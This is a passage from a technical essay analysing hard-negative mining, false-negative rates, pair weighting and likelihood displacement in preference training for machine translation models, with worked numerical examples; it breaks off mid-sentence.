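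Hard negatives still enter the dataset through the ranking. In one published example, the Chinese source describes steering-wheel shift paddles for the Axela and the Atenza, two Mazda cars. The worst candidate repeats "Kuga", the name of a Ford, many times, and forms an easy pair with the best candidate (fused scores 0.18 and 0.87). The second-worst candidate, a partial hallucination, translates the phrase correctly but puts "Kuga Escape" in front of it. It is paired with a correct translation (0.35 and 0.64). This pair is hard because its members are closer together in the ranking; the method has no step for finding translations that KIWI-XXL overrated. The loss gives such pairs less weight than easy ones.

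Wang and colleagues started with about 28,000 source sentences, deleted duplicate translations and excluded pairs whose KIWI-XXL scores differed by less than 2 points, which left about 20,000 sentences. The classifier graded about 160,000 translations, or eight for each remaining sentence, so the filtering must have come first and used no information about faithfulness.

A small difference in $q$ can mean that two translations are about equally good or that the estimator has missed an error. If KIWI-XXL gave both A and B a score of 85, the filter would discard the pair as too similar, even though the classifier could have told them apart. The filter may therefore have discarded some of the cases that mining is meant to find, though it would keep those in which KIWI-XXL scores the flawed translation well above the good one.

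### When multiplication corrects a ranking

Suppose the good translation has coefficient $m_g$ and the unfaithful one has $m_u$. Multiplication ranks the good translation first if $q_g m_g > q_u m_u$, which is the same as

$$\frac{q_u}{q_g} < \frac{m_g}{m_u}$$

The comparison depends on the ratio of the quality scores. If the good translation is a full match, the unfaithful one can score up to 1.43 times as high and still rank below it if the classifier labels it a high partial match. The limit rises to 3.33 for a low partial match and 10 for no match. The rule gives these results for the three published examples.

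| Source | Flawed translation | Better translation | $q_u/q_g$ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | 80.08 × 0.3 = 24.0 | 73.88 | 1.08 | Corrected |
| Sichuan chicken | 62.01 × 0.7 = 43.4 | 54.49 | 1.14 | Corrected |
| Recycling notice | 69.38 × 0.7 = 48.6 | 45.48 | 1.53 | Still wrong |

Wang and colleagues' own formula leaves KIWI-XXL's wrong ranking of the recycling notice translations (*nur restentleerte Gebinde*) unchanged, although they use this example to argue that their classifier overrides it. The translation that drops both "only" and "completely" still scores 3 points higher than the one that drops just "completely". The coefficient would have to be below 0.66 to reverse the order.

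The labels in this example are also questionable. Wang and colleagues say the worse translation has a major omission, yet the classifier labeled it a high partial match. The label "low partial match" would have reduced its score to 20.8 and corrected the order. They say the other translation, which GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded, has a minor omission. The prompt defines that as a high partial match, but the classifier labeled it a full match. The stricter label would have reduced its score to 31.8 and made the ranking error larger.

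Adding the model's confidence is unlikely to help here. The worse translation came from the base model itself and the better one is oddly worded, so the base model probably assigns the worse one a higher probability.

Multiplication has one clear advantage over addition, because its penalty is largest for the translations that the estimator rates highly. A label of "high partial match" reduces the quality score by 30%, so a translation with that label can never score above 70, and a full match with a KIWI-XXL score above 70 will always rank higher. Multiplication can still rank the translations wrongly when KIWI-XXL gives the faithful one a low score, as it did with the recycling notice. It would also narrowly fail on the numbers from the addition example. If the unfaithful translation were a high partial match, it would get 63 points and the faithful one 62.

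Because the rule depends on ratios, it also depends on where the scale starts. MetricX-24-XXL, which also ranked the recycling translations wrongly, runs from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst, so a pipeline has to reverse the scores before multiplying. Subtracting each score from 25 gives 20.97 for the worse translation and 19.75 for the better one. The ratio is only 1.06, so a coefficient of 0.7 easily corrects the order.

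Stricter coefficients would correct more rankings. Wang and colleagues tested a binary version that sets the coefficient to zero for everything except a full match. No unfaithful translation can then outrank a full match, but all unfaithful translations tie, so B scores no higher than E. Models trained this way had almost the same average Coverage Score as those trained with the standard coefficients (97.90 against 97.87) but a lower XCOMET score (89.02 against 89.67). A milder version, with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.5 for the two partial levels, lowered the Coverage Score to 97.53. It would correct a wrong ranking only up to a score ratio of 1.11, which is too low even for the chicken sentence.

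Wang and colleagues also tried changing the lowest coefficient from 0.1 to 0, and the Coverage Score fell by 0.16 points to 97.71. They take this as evidence that a floor above zero protects against the classifier's mistakes. This is possible, but a translation with a coefficient of 0.1 would usually come last anyway, so the change should alter few pairs. Some of the drop may be ordinary variation between training runs.

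### Mining flawed solutions in mathematics

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) specify the same idea more fully for mathematics, where a program can compare a solution with a known answer. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (first posted in December 2025), they look for solutions that a model writes with confidence and that resemble a correct solution but contain a serious flaw. The model's confidence serves roughly the same purpose as the quality score in translation, and a verifier replaces the faithfulness check.

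The verifier compares each step of a solution with a reference solution. It measures similarity with text embeddings, finds missing or unnecessary steps with a sequence aligner, detects contradictions with a language model trained to recognise them, and checks formulas with algebra software. These checks produce six error scores. Lu and colleagues combine all six into a "wrongness" score, and four of them into an "absurdity" score that ignores the final answer and focuses on the reasoning.

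In the paper's example, John buys four notebooks at $3 each, gets a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The correct change is $9.20. The mined solution correctly calculates the discounted price of $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20 and answers $8. Its error scores are in the last column.

| Error score | Weight in wrongness | Weight in absurdity | Notebook example |
|---|---|---|---|
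| Wrong final answer | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Contradictions between steps | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Wrong formulas or arithmetic | 0.15 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Content that departs from the reference | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Missing or superfluous steps | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The weighted sums are 0.37 for wrongness and 0.17 for absurdity. Lu and colleagues accept a negative if its wrongness is between 0.3 and 0.7 and at least one score for structure or logic is elevated. The notebook solution qualifies because its last two steps contradict each other.

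They report what each stage of the selection removed:

1. They began with about 600,000 solutions and discarded the empty, truncated and nonsensical ones, which left about 520,000.
2. They removed solutions with a correct answer and six error scores below 0.05, which left about 380,000.
3. They removed solutions with a wrongness above 0.9 and an absurdity above 0.8, which left about 280,000.
4. From the remainder they built about 10,000 pairs whose rejected solution met the criteria above.

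The *M2PO* preprint has no equivalent of the upper limit of 0.7 and relies on a high quality score to exclude hopeless answers. The lower limit of 0.3 excludes most solutions with sound reasoning and one small arithmetic mistake, because a wrong final answer contributes only 0.25. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning can still qualify, because the other five weights add up to 0.75.

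The selection depends partly on judgement. Lu and colleagues do not give a number for "high confidence" or for an "elevated" error score, and they say they chose the weights by experience. A correct solution that takes an unusual route could also score badly for content and structure, because the verifier compares both with a single reference solution. But the final answer provides a firm check on most labels, which a translation estimator does not have.

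Lu and colleagues also avoid using a language model as a judge, partly because such judges tend to favour their own output. That concern applies to the ACL version of *M2PO*, where GPT-4o-mini grades its own translations alongside those of the base model. *M2PO* has an advantage in where its candidates come from, because half of those in the ACL version come from GemmaX2-28-9B, one of the two models that Wang and colleagues train. Lu and colleagues take their mathematical solutions from a model with 7 billion parameters and train one with 1.5 billion, so some of the mined errors may be ones that the smaller model would never make.

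## How many mined negatives are really good answers?

Mining labels a translation as a negative when the quality estimator rates it highly but the faithfulness check flags it. Sometimes the check is wrong, and the translation is a false negative. Selecting on disagreement therefore collects both unfaithful translations that the estimator overrates and faithful ones that the check underrates.

Free translations are especially at risk of being mined as negatives. The free version of the hospital notice, "On Monday only the emergency department will be open", omits the clinic and replaces "closed" with "open". If a word aligner links only *am Montag* and *der Notaufnahme*, this translation covers four of the ten German words, or 40%. B omits the emergency department but covers 60%, so any threshold that flags B also flags the free translation.

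In the preference dataset that Wu and colleagues built with the aligner WSPAlign, one rejected answer is a human translation that is clumsy but leaves nothing out. The translator had a speaker say "we can probably work it out" and repeated "I think" several times. This translation scored 79.87 and lost to ChatGPT's more literal "this issue can be resolved", which scored 94.03. In another pair, DeepL's translation dropped the first half of a sentence about a flat and still scored 69.97, only about ten points below the clumsy translation.

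Most of the chosen translations in that dataset came from ChatGPT, and a large share of the human translations became rejected answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that human translations can be poor, and one of their examples does omit a person's name. But human translators may also rephrase more freely, so an aligner can link fewer words, and some of the rejected human translations are probably good.

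### Why rare errors are hard to mine

The share of mined negatives that are real depends on how rare unfaithful translations are and how often the check raises a false alarm. The following calculation uses assumed rates for 1,000 candidates that the estimator rates highly:

- 60 candidates are unfaithful, and the check flags 70% of them, which gives 42 real negatives.
- 940 candidates are faithful, and the check flags 10% of them, which gives 94 false negatives.

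Mining then yields 136 negatives, of which only 42, or 31%, should be rejected. The check correctly passes about nine in ten faithful translations, but there are so many of them that the ones it wrongly flags outnumber the real errors it finds. If it flagged only 2% of the faithful candidates, it would produce 19 false negatives, and 69% of the mined negatives would be ones that should be rejected.

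In general, if $p$ is the share of candidates that are unfaithful, $d$ the share of those that the check detects and $a$ its false-alarm rate, the share of mined negatives that are real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,a}$$

The next table keeps the detection rate at 70%.

| Unfaithful candidates | Real negatives at 10% false alarms | Real negatives at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18% | 52% |
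| 6% | 31% | 69% |
| 12% | 49% | 83% |

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than detecting more errors. Catching all 60 unfaithful candidates with a 10% false-alarm rate would raise the share of mined negatives that are actually unfaithful only from 31% to 39%. At the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 4.5% for that share to exceed half.

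The assumed 6% has some basis, since the ACL version of *M2PO* puts the share of partial errors at about 6–7%. The share among highly rated candidates could be lower, because KIWI-XXL gives most unfaithful translations low scores. A better estimator leaves fewer real errors among the candidates it rates highly, so a larger proportion of the mined negatives are false negatives. However, *M2PO* samples training candidates at a temperature of 0.8 and test translations at 0.3, so errors are probably more common in the training pool.

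### How well the checks match human labels

Wang and colleagues compared their two faithfulness checks, and KIWI-XXL, with the human labels in *HalOmi*. The correlations, multiplied by 100, were as follows.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| WSPAlign | 61.97 | 63.70 |
| KIWI-XXL | 61.37 | 54.27 |
| Four-level classifier | 73.99 | 71.22 |

The October 2025 preprint used WSPAlign to overrule KIWI-XXL, but for hallucinations the two match human judgement almost equally well. When they disagree about a possible hallucination, there is little reason to trust WSPAlign more, and the rarity of errors favours KIWI-XXL. The case for WSPAlign is stronger for omissions, where its correlation is more than 9 points higher. This makes sense because counting unlinked source words is a direct way to detect missing content.

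The published correlations and average scores allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. A partial hallucination lowers WSPAlign's average score from 64.4 to 45.9, and a partial omission lowers it by about as much. Together with the correlations, these drops imply that scores within one severity level have a standard deviation of about 18 points. A partial error therefore lowers the score by only about one standard deviation, so scores with and without a partial error overlap heavily.

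If the scores at each level follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 10% of the faithful translations will catch only about 40% of the partial errors. The 1,000 candidates would then yield 24 real negatives and 94 false ones, so only 20% would be real. A stricter threshold with 2% false alarms would raise that share to about 32%, but it would find only 9 of the 60 unfaithful translations. On this estimate, most of the negatives that Wang and colleagues mined with WSPAlign were good translations. The actual share of real negatives could be higher, because *HalOmi* includes languages with little training data, and an aligner is probably less accurate on those than on German or Chinese.

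WSPAlign also misses some unfaithful translations. Wu and colleagues warn that a model can get a high alignment score by copying the source text, because the aligner links each copied word to the same word in the source, so WSPAlign might not flag the Chinese translation that left "evacuated" in English.

The four-level classifier has higher correlations but seems to raise many false alarms. It correctly labelled 88.1% of the partial hallucinations but only 54.3% of the translations without hallucinations. For omissions, the figures were 77.9% and 64.6%. Some of the apparent false alarms are correct flags, because a translation without a hallucination can still omit something. At least 360 of the 1,120 translations without hallucinations do, since only 760 translations in the whole set have no omission. The label "high partial match" also covers minor mistranslations, which *HalOmi* does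 not count as hallucinations or omissions.

The classifier flagged about 35% of the translations without omissions. Suppose, generously, that only a third of those flags were mistakes, for a false-alarm rate of about 12%. If 6% of candidates were unfaithful and the classifier detected 78% of them, only about 30% of the mined negatives would actually be unfaithful. A developer using this classifier would do better to count only "low partial match" and "no match" as unfaithful, though this would miss many smaller errors.

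### Mislabelled negatives in search

Search researchers have studied false negatives for longer and have measured the effects of correcting them. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, first posted as *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*. They examined collections in which each search query has one or more relevant passages and a list of hard negatives. In MS MARCO, the largest collection, annotators had looked at only a few passages per query, and developers treated every unlabeled passage as irrelevant.

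GPT-4o-mini first looked for false negatives by comparing each query's hard negatives with its known relevant passages and flagging any that also seemed relevant. GPT-4o, which is more accurate and more expensive, then rechecked the queries with flagged negatives. The table shows how many queries had at least one false negative according to each model.

| Collection | Queries | Flagged by GPT-4o-mini | Confirmed by GPT-4o | Share of flags confirmed | Share of all queries |
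|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 391,965 | 326,301 | 83% | 67% |
| FiQA-2018 | 5,500 | 3,632 | 1,833 | 50% | 33% |
| NQ | 58,568 | 32,184 | 19,199 | 60% | 33% |
| FEVER | 29,096 | 7,764 | 3,577 | 46% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 11,268 | 4,756 | 42% | 6% |
| SCIDOCSRR | 12,655 | 2,068 | 351 | 17% | 3% |

The study's text gives the MS MARCO share as 56%, but these counts give 67%. A much smaller share of individual passages is mislabeled, because each query has about 15 to 100 hard negatives and 58% of the affected queries had only one false negative.

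The table also shows the effect of rarity. GPT-4o confirmed 83% of the cheaper model's flags in MS MARCO, where false negatives are common, but only 17% in SCIDOCSRR, where they are rare. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the collections also differ in difficulty and both percentages depend on GPT-4o's verdicts. But the calculation does predict this pattern, and partial errors in translation are about as rare as false negatives in the last two collections.

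Thakur and colleagues then trained search models on different versions of the data and tested them on BEIR, a benchmark of search tasks. The score, multiplied by 100 here, measures how well a model orders its top ten results. Seven of the 16 test datasets had no counterpart in the training data.

| Training data | E5, all 16 datasets | E5, 7 unseen | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, 7 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
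| Unchanged | 50.8 | 42.5 | 50.4 | 44.1 |
| Affected queries removed | 50.6 | 42.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Only false negatives removed | 51.1 | 43.1 | 50.2 | 43.3 |
| False negatives relabelled as relevant | 51.5 | 44.5 | 51.8 | 45.4 |

Relabelling the false negatives improved both models, while removing them helped E5 slightly and made Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra relevant passages rather than from eliminating the wrong labels.

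False negatives could do more damage in translation than in search. In search, a false negative is one of dozens of negatives for the same query, but a preference pair has only one rejected answer. If that answer is better than the chosen one, the pair trains the model to prefer the worse translation. Relabelling is also harder, because a wrongly rejected translation can become a chosen answer only if the dataset has a worse translation to pair it with.

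The corrected labels in the search data also contain errors. Three people judged 670 of the hard negatives without seeing the models' verdicts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.39 with GPT-4o and 0.32 with GPT-4o-mini. For one query about which of two named magazines was about food, GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines. Model judges with this level of agreement can improve a dataset, but they cannot establish exactly how many of its labels are wrong.

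### Remedies and their costs

The two-stage design suits mining because the stronger, more expensive judge has to check only the flagged cases. If this second judge confirmed 90% of the real negatives and 20% of the false ones among the 136 in the calculation, 38 real and 19 false negatives would remain. The real share would rise from 31% to 67%. The gain will be smaller if both judges make the same mistakes, such as mistaking free wording for an omission.

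Regrading with GPT-4o would be affordable at this scale. GPT-4o is about eight times as expensive as GPT-4o-mini, based on the prices that Thakur and colleagues give. At that ratio, regrading all 160,000 translations in the ACL version of *M2PO* would cost about 75 dollars, and regrading only the flagged ones would cost less.

Search researchers use language models in this way too. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026), a multilingual dataset of questions and answers, cites work in which a language model removed false negatives more effectively than a score threshold. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* has GPT-4o grade 40 candidates per query for completeness and accuracy, using the known relevant passage as a guide. If fewer than 30 negatives remain, a language model writes new ones. A translation developer could also create negatives by deleting a clause from a faithful translation.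 These would almost certainly be labelled correctly, but such artificial errors may not resemble the ones that models make.

Graded penalties can also limit the damage from each false alarm. Suppose a faithful translation scores 90 on KIWI-XXL, but the classifier wrongly labels it a high partial match. Wang and colleagues' standard coefficients lower its score to 63, so it still outranks weaker candidates. Their strict version lowers it to zero, the same score as the thank-you note.

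In training, the strict version lowered the XCOMET score by 0.65 points and barely improved faithfulness. Wang and colleagues attribute this to strict penalties discarding useful information about partly correct translations. False alarms could produce the same result, because the strict version also discards good translations that the classifier mislabelled. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. If they were, an even milder set of penalties should have achieved a higher XCOMET score, but it reached only 89.55. The differences are small, and Wang and colleagues report only one result per setting.

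Changing the training loss can also reduce the effect of wrong labels. *ARHN* (2026), a study of relabelling in search, describes earlier work that makes a model less sensitive to doubtful negatives without correcting their labels.

**Discarding doubtful cases.** Wu and colleagues drop a pair if the two coverage scores differ by less than 5 points or if a sentence-similarity model scores the translations' similarity above 0.9 out of 1. They also drop it if the chosen translation overlaps too much with the source text, which removes copied sentences. These rules take little compute, but the similarity limit can remove the pairs that mining is meant to find. Two translations that differ only in the word "not" may get a very high similarity score, although one reverses the meaning.

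Having people label a whole dataset is expensive, but they can check a random sample to estimate how much of it is wrong. If translators checked 200 randomly selected mined negatives and found that 62 deserved rejection, the share of all mined negatives that deserve rejection would probably be between 25% and 37%. At the pace of the linguists who worked with Agrawal and colleagues, this check would take about two hours per language pair. Wang and colleagues don't mention such a check in their account of how they built the preprint's dataset.

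## What does a preference model learn from these pairs?

A preference model learns from the differences between chosen and rejected answers. In most datasets, the chosen answers are more fluent and a little more faithful, so a model can predict most labels from fluency alone. In a mined pair, the rejected answer often reads better than the chosen one, and only faithfulness explains the label.

### A reward model with two features

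Suppose a reward model sees two numbers for each translation, its fluency $u$ and its faithfulness $v$, and computes the reward as $r = w_u u + w_v v$. Both weights start at zero. If the chosen answer in a pair exceeds the rejected one by $\Delta u$ in fluency and $\Delta v$ in faithfulness, one gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the weights by

$$\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(\text{gap})\big)\,(\Delta u, \Delta v)$$

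where the gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, set to 1 here. All gaps are zero at the start, so the factor $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$ is 0.5, and the first step moves the weights by half the average difference in the dataset.

Suppose the chosen answer in an ordinary pair differs from the rejected one by (2, 0.5), so it is much more fluent and slightly more faithful. In a mined pair the difference is (−0.5, 1), as with the recycling notice, whose more faithful version was oddly worded. A positive gap in the table means that the model ranks the pair correctly after the first step.

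| Training data | Fluency weight | Faithfulness weight | Gap, ordinary pair | Gap, mined pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 1 | 0.25 | 2.13 | −0.25 |
| Half ordinary, half mined | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Mined pairs only | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.63 |

A model trained only on ordinary pairs gives fluency four times the weight of faithfulness and ranks the mined pair incorrectly. More ordinary pairs would not help, because every training step adds a multiple of (2, 0.5) to the fluency and faithfulness weights, which keeps the ratio at four to one. A model trained on an even mixture of ordinary and mined pairs gives both features the same weight and ranks both pairs correctly. A model trained only on mined pairs gives fluency a negative weight, so it would score the clumsier of two equally faithful translations higher.

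After one training step, the model ranks both kinds of pair correctly if mined pairs make up between about 29% and 89% of the data. Longer training lowers the minimum share, because the loss gives more weight to pairs that the model still gets wrong. With 10% mined pairs, the model first ranks them correctly at the seventh step. Real models face a harder task, since they aren't given a faithfulness score and must learn to detect missing or invented content from the text. The example also assumes that every label is right.

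### Which pairs count most

The factor $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, which makes easy negatives nearly useless, rises towards 1 for pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly. If the rejected answer scores six points higher, the factor is 0.9975. This makes mined pairs useful for correcting a model biased towards fluency, because the model will misrank them. It also magnifies labelling mistakes. If the dataset wrongly labels a free translation as rejected, a model that correctly scores it higher gets the largest updates.

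The effect is much weaker in CPO, where the gap is the difference in log probability multiplied by $\beta$, which is usually 0.1. If the model assigns the chosen translation a thousand times the probability of the rejected one, the factor is 0.33. If the probabilities are reversed, the factor is 0.67, only twice as large.

*M2PO* multiplies each pair's loss by a further weight that favours wide gaps in the fused score. In the October 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues set the weight of pair $i$ to

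$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\Delta r_i/0.3)}{\sum_j \exp(\Delta r_j/0.3)}$$

where $\Delta r_i$ is the difference between the two fused scores and 0.3 is a temperature. Low temperatures exaggerate differences. A pair with a gap of 2.5 gets about 790 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 0.5, which swamps the factor of two from the CPO loss.

If the fused scores of the 16 candidates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the pair of best and worst candidates receives about 95% of the weight, the next pair about 4%, and the other six pairs share the remaining 1%. All three pairing methods in the preprint include the best and worst candidates, which may be why they performed so similarly. But when Wang and colleagues removed the multi-pair step, XCOMET scores fell by 1.02 points for translation out of English and 0.15 for translation into English. The drop out of English is larger than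 expected from pairs with so little weight.

Under this weighting, many of the translations that the preprint's method mines count for almost nothing in the pairwise loss. A mined negative's high quality score offsets its low alignment score, so its total tends to land near the middle of the ranking, where the pairs have narrow gaps.

In the ACL version, Wang and colleagues made each pair's weight proportional to its score gap. In their Mazda shift paddles example, the gap is 0.69 for the easy pair and 0.29 for the harder one, so the weights would be about 70 to 30 if these were the only pairs. If we undo the logistic function that the ACL version applies to the scores, the preprint's rule would weight the same pairs roughly 1,650 to 1.

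In the two-feature example with an even mixture, a weighting of 790 to 1 against the mined pairs reduces their share of the first step to about 0.1%. The model then ranks them wrongly, much as if they were absent. A 70 to 30 weighting leaves their share at 30%, just above the 29% required for the model to rank them correctly.

Wang and colleagues say they give ambiguous pairs less weight to prevent overfitting in the range where quality estimators are unreliable. This concern is reasonable, because many mined negatives may be good translations and a wide gap makes the label more likely to be correct. But the weight depends only on the gap, so a correctly labelled hard pair loses as much influence as a mislabelled pair with the same gap. Weighting pairs by the faithfulness check's confidence, or by agreement between two checks, would target the labelling problem more directly.

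Both versions also include a ranking loss, which covers all the candidates for a sentence at once and does not use the pair weights. It turns the scores into target proportions and trains the model to divide its probability among the candidates in those proportions. In the ACL version the targets are nearly equal, because the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the temperature is 1. In the Mazda example, the best translation's target is only about twice that of the translation that repeats "Kuga". If the model already gives a bad candidate a very low probability, this loss raises it. That could explain why a moderate weight on the ranking loss worked best. The Coverage Score was 97.15 without the loss, 97.87 at a weight of 0.5 and 97.28 at a weight of 2.

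### Likelihood displacement

Agrawal and colleagues warned that the pairwise loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable. Suppose a model gives A, the complete translation of the hospital notice, a probability of 10%, and gives B, which omits the emergency department, 8%. (Real probabilities for whole sentences are far smaller.) If training lowers A to 5% and B to 1%, A goes from 1.25 times to five times as probable as B, so the loss falls. But the combined probability of the two translations has dropped by 12 percentage points, which must go to other outputs, and those could be worse than either.

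In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log probability of the chosen answers even as the loss falls. They produced it by training models with DPO on just one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

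A language model chooses its next token by comparing its internal state, a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. If the vectors lay on a single scale from agreement to refusal, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, then "No" minus "Never" would be 1, which is the direction of "Yes". A step of 1 in that direction would lower the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but raise the score of "Yes" by 1.

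Training also changes the token vectors, so the chosen word does not always lose probability. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the downward pressure on it grows as its vector becomes more closely aligned with that of the rejected word. For longer answers they derive a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\ \sum_j h^l_j \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^w_k \Big\|^2$$

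Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen answer, and $h^l_j$ is the corresponding embedding for token $j$ of the rejected one. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly.

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. Training on low-scoring sets raised the probability of the chosen answers, while higher scores led to larger drops. Pal and colleagues (2024) had suggested a simpler warning sign, a low edit distance (few changes between the two texts), but it did not predict displacement in these tests.

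A pair of nearly identical translations is therefore not necessarily dangerous. A and B share their first seven words, and because each word's probability depends only on the source and the words before it, these seven probabilities cancel out in the loss. The loss then depends only on what follows "Monday", where the model must make the choice the pair should teach, either ending the sentence or continuing with the exception.

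The formula also suggests that invented content is riskier than omitted content. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high CHES scores often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. Suppose every word had the same hidden embedding, with a length of 1. A has 12 words, B has 7, and C, which invents the building work, has 16. The score would be 12 × 7 − 12² = −60 for A over B, but 12 × 16 − 12² = 48 for A over C. Real embeddings differ from word to word, and Razin and colleagues tested on chat data, so the exact numbers aren't reliable for translation.

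Displacement can reverse the intended effect of training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The answers in a mined pair differ more clearly in quality than two refusals do, but that difference doesn't prevent displacement if the model represents both answers in nearly the same way.

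The effect extends beyond training examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that both the chosen and the rejected answers in test data are much less probable after DPO than before.

### The imitation term

The usual remedy is an imitation term, like the second term of the CPO loss. In the CPO formula as written, this term has a much larger gradient than the preference term. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preference term's gradient with respect to each answer's log probability has a magnitude of at most 0.1, and of 0.05 when the model assigns both answers the same probability. The imitation term pushes up the chosen answer's log probability with a gradient of magnitude 1. Many implementations average the imitation term over tokens, which reduces this magnitude to 0.05 for a 20-token translation, about the same as the preference term's.

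*M2PO* applies the term only to the candidate with the best fused score. In this preprint, Wang and colleagues removed each part of the loss in turn and measured each resulting model's average XCOMET score.

| Preprint, ALMA-7B | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 91.67 | 84.23 |
| Full *M2PO* loss | 93.53 | 88.56 |
| Without the pairwise preference loss | 92.41 | 87.03 |
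| Without the ranking loss | 92.58 | 87.93 |
| Without the imitation term | 88.26 | 83.13 |

Removing the imitation term from *M2PO* lowered scores by more than five points both into and out of English, leaving the model worse than it was before training. A model trained without the pairwise loss still kept about 40% of the total improvement when translating out of English and 65% when translating into English. A good part of *M2PO*'s improvement therefore comes from imitating the best candidate and matching the overall ranking, without any pairwise comparison of chosen and rejected translations.

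Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward over-optimisation, in which the model's reward rises while its writing gets worse. Likelihood displacement is at least as plausible. Without the imitation term, the two remaining losses depend only on the candidates' relative probabilities, so all sixteen could become less probable together without changing either loss. The probabilities of the chosen translations would show which explanation is right, but the preprint does not report them.

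The collapse does not always happen. In the ACL version, Wang and colleagues did not test the CPO loss without its imitation term, but they did replace the whole loss with others, including DPO and SimPO, which both lack an imitation term. (SimPO uses average log probabilities and no reference model.) The resulting models still scored 89.15 and 89.55 on XCOMET, compared with 89.67 for CPO and 87.16 for the base model. These experiments used a different base model and different weights from the preprint, so we can't tell which change prevented the collapse.

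An imitation term does not guarantee success either. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained with CPO, which includes such a term, on pairs whose chosen answer was always a human translation. The pairs were limited to those in which a reference-free version of XCOMET rated the human translation higher. The model's score on the same metric fell from 87.80 to 81.95 for translation into English and from 91.91 to 86.97 for translation out of English. Training the model to imitate the same human translations without any rejected answers raised the scores slightly, to 88.04 and 92.35. So the comparison with rejected answers caused the drop, and the imitation term was too weak to prevent it.

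Changing the data can work better than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding an imitation term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but that keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised it more. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly. A filter this strict could remove many of the hard pairs that mining is meant to find. A developer could instead use CHES to choose among several faithful translations for each mined negative, keeping the one that the model represents most differently from the negative.

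### How hard should a rejected answer be?

In experiments with different measures of difficulty, moderately difficult pairs mostly worked best. The experiment closest to mining is by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who sampled 50 translations per sentence from one model and built nine preference datasets with different average qualities. They trained a model on each with CPO. The best results came from chosen translations that scored about 5% above the model's normal output and rejected ones that scored about 10% below it. If the model's normal translations averaged 90, the chosen ones would average about 94.5 and the rejected ones about 81. Results were worse when the rejected translations were extremely good or extremely bad, or when the gap between chosen and rejected translations was too wide.

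Tuning the difficulty helped only slightly. The best tuned dataset raised the score by 0.23 points for translation into English and 0.18 points out of English, compared with an untuned dataset from the same model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also used the same metric to select the pairs and test the models in this experiment. Because that metric overrates mined negatives, it would score them too high for them to be rejected. The results therefore support using pairs with moderate differences in estimated quality, but they cannot show what happens when a translation has high estimated quality and low faithfulness.

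*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for DPO on general tasks. It recommends choosing the answer with the highest reward and rejecting one whose reward is two standard deviations below the average for that prompt. In practice, it rejects the lowest-scoring of five random answers. This only loosely approximates the recommendation, because the lowest of five samples from a bell curve is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The approximation still works, which suggests that the rejected answer's exact position matters less than avoiding the extremes.

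*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answer limits how good the trained model can become, and that making the rejected answer worse brings little benefit once the contrast is sufficient. Consistent with this, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also found that when they always used the base model's own translation as the chosen answer, CPO barely improved translation into English and slightly worsened translation out of English. When mining, finding an excellent chosen answer to pair with B may therefore be worth more effort than finding a slightly more deceptive version of B.

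*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether pairs should have a strong contrast or minimal differences, and derives an ideal source of rejected answers for DPO. If the chosen answers come from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and training should produce the target model $\pi^*$, the rejected answers should follow the distribution

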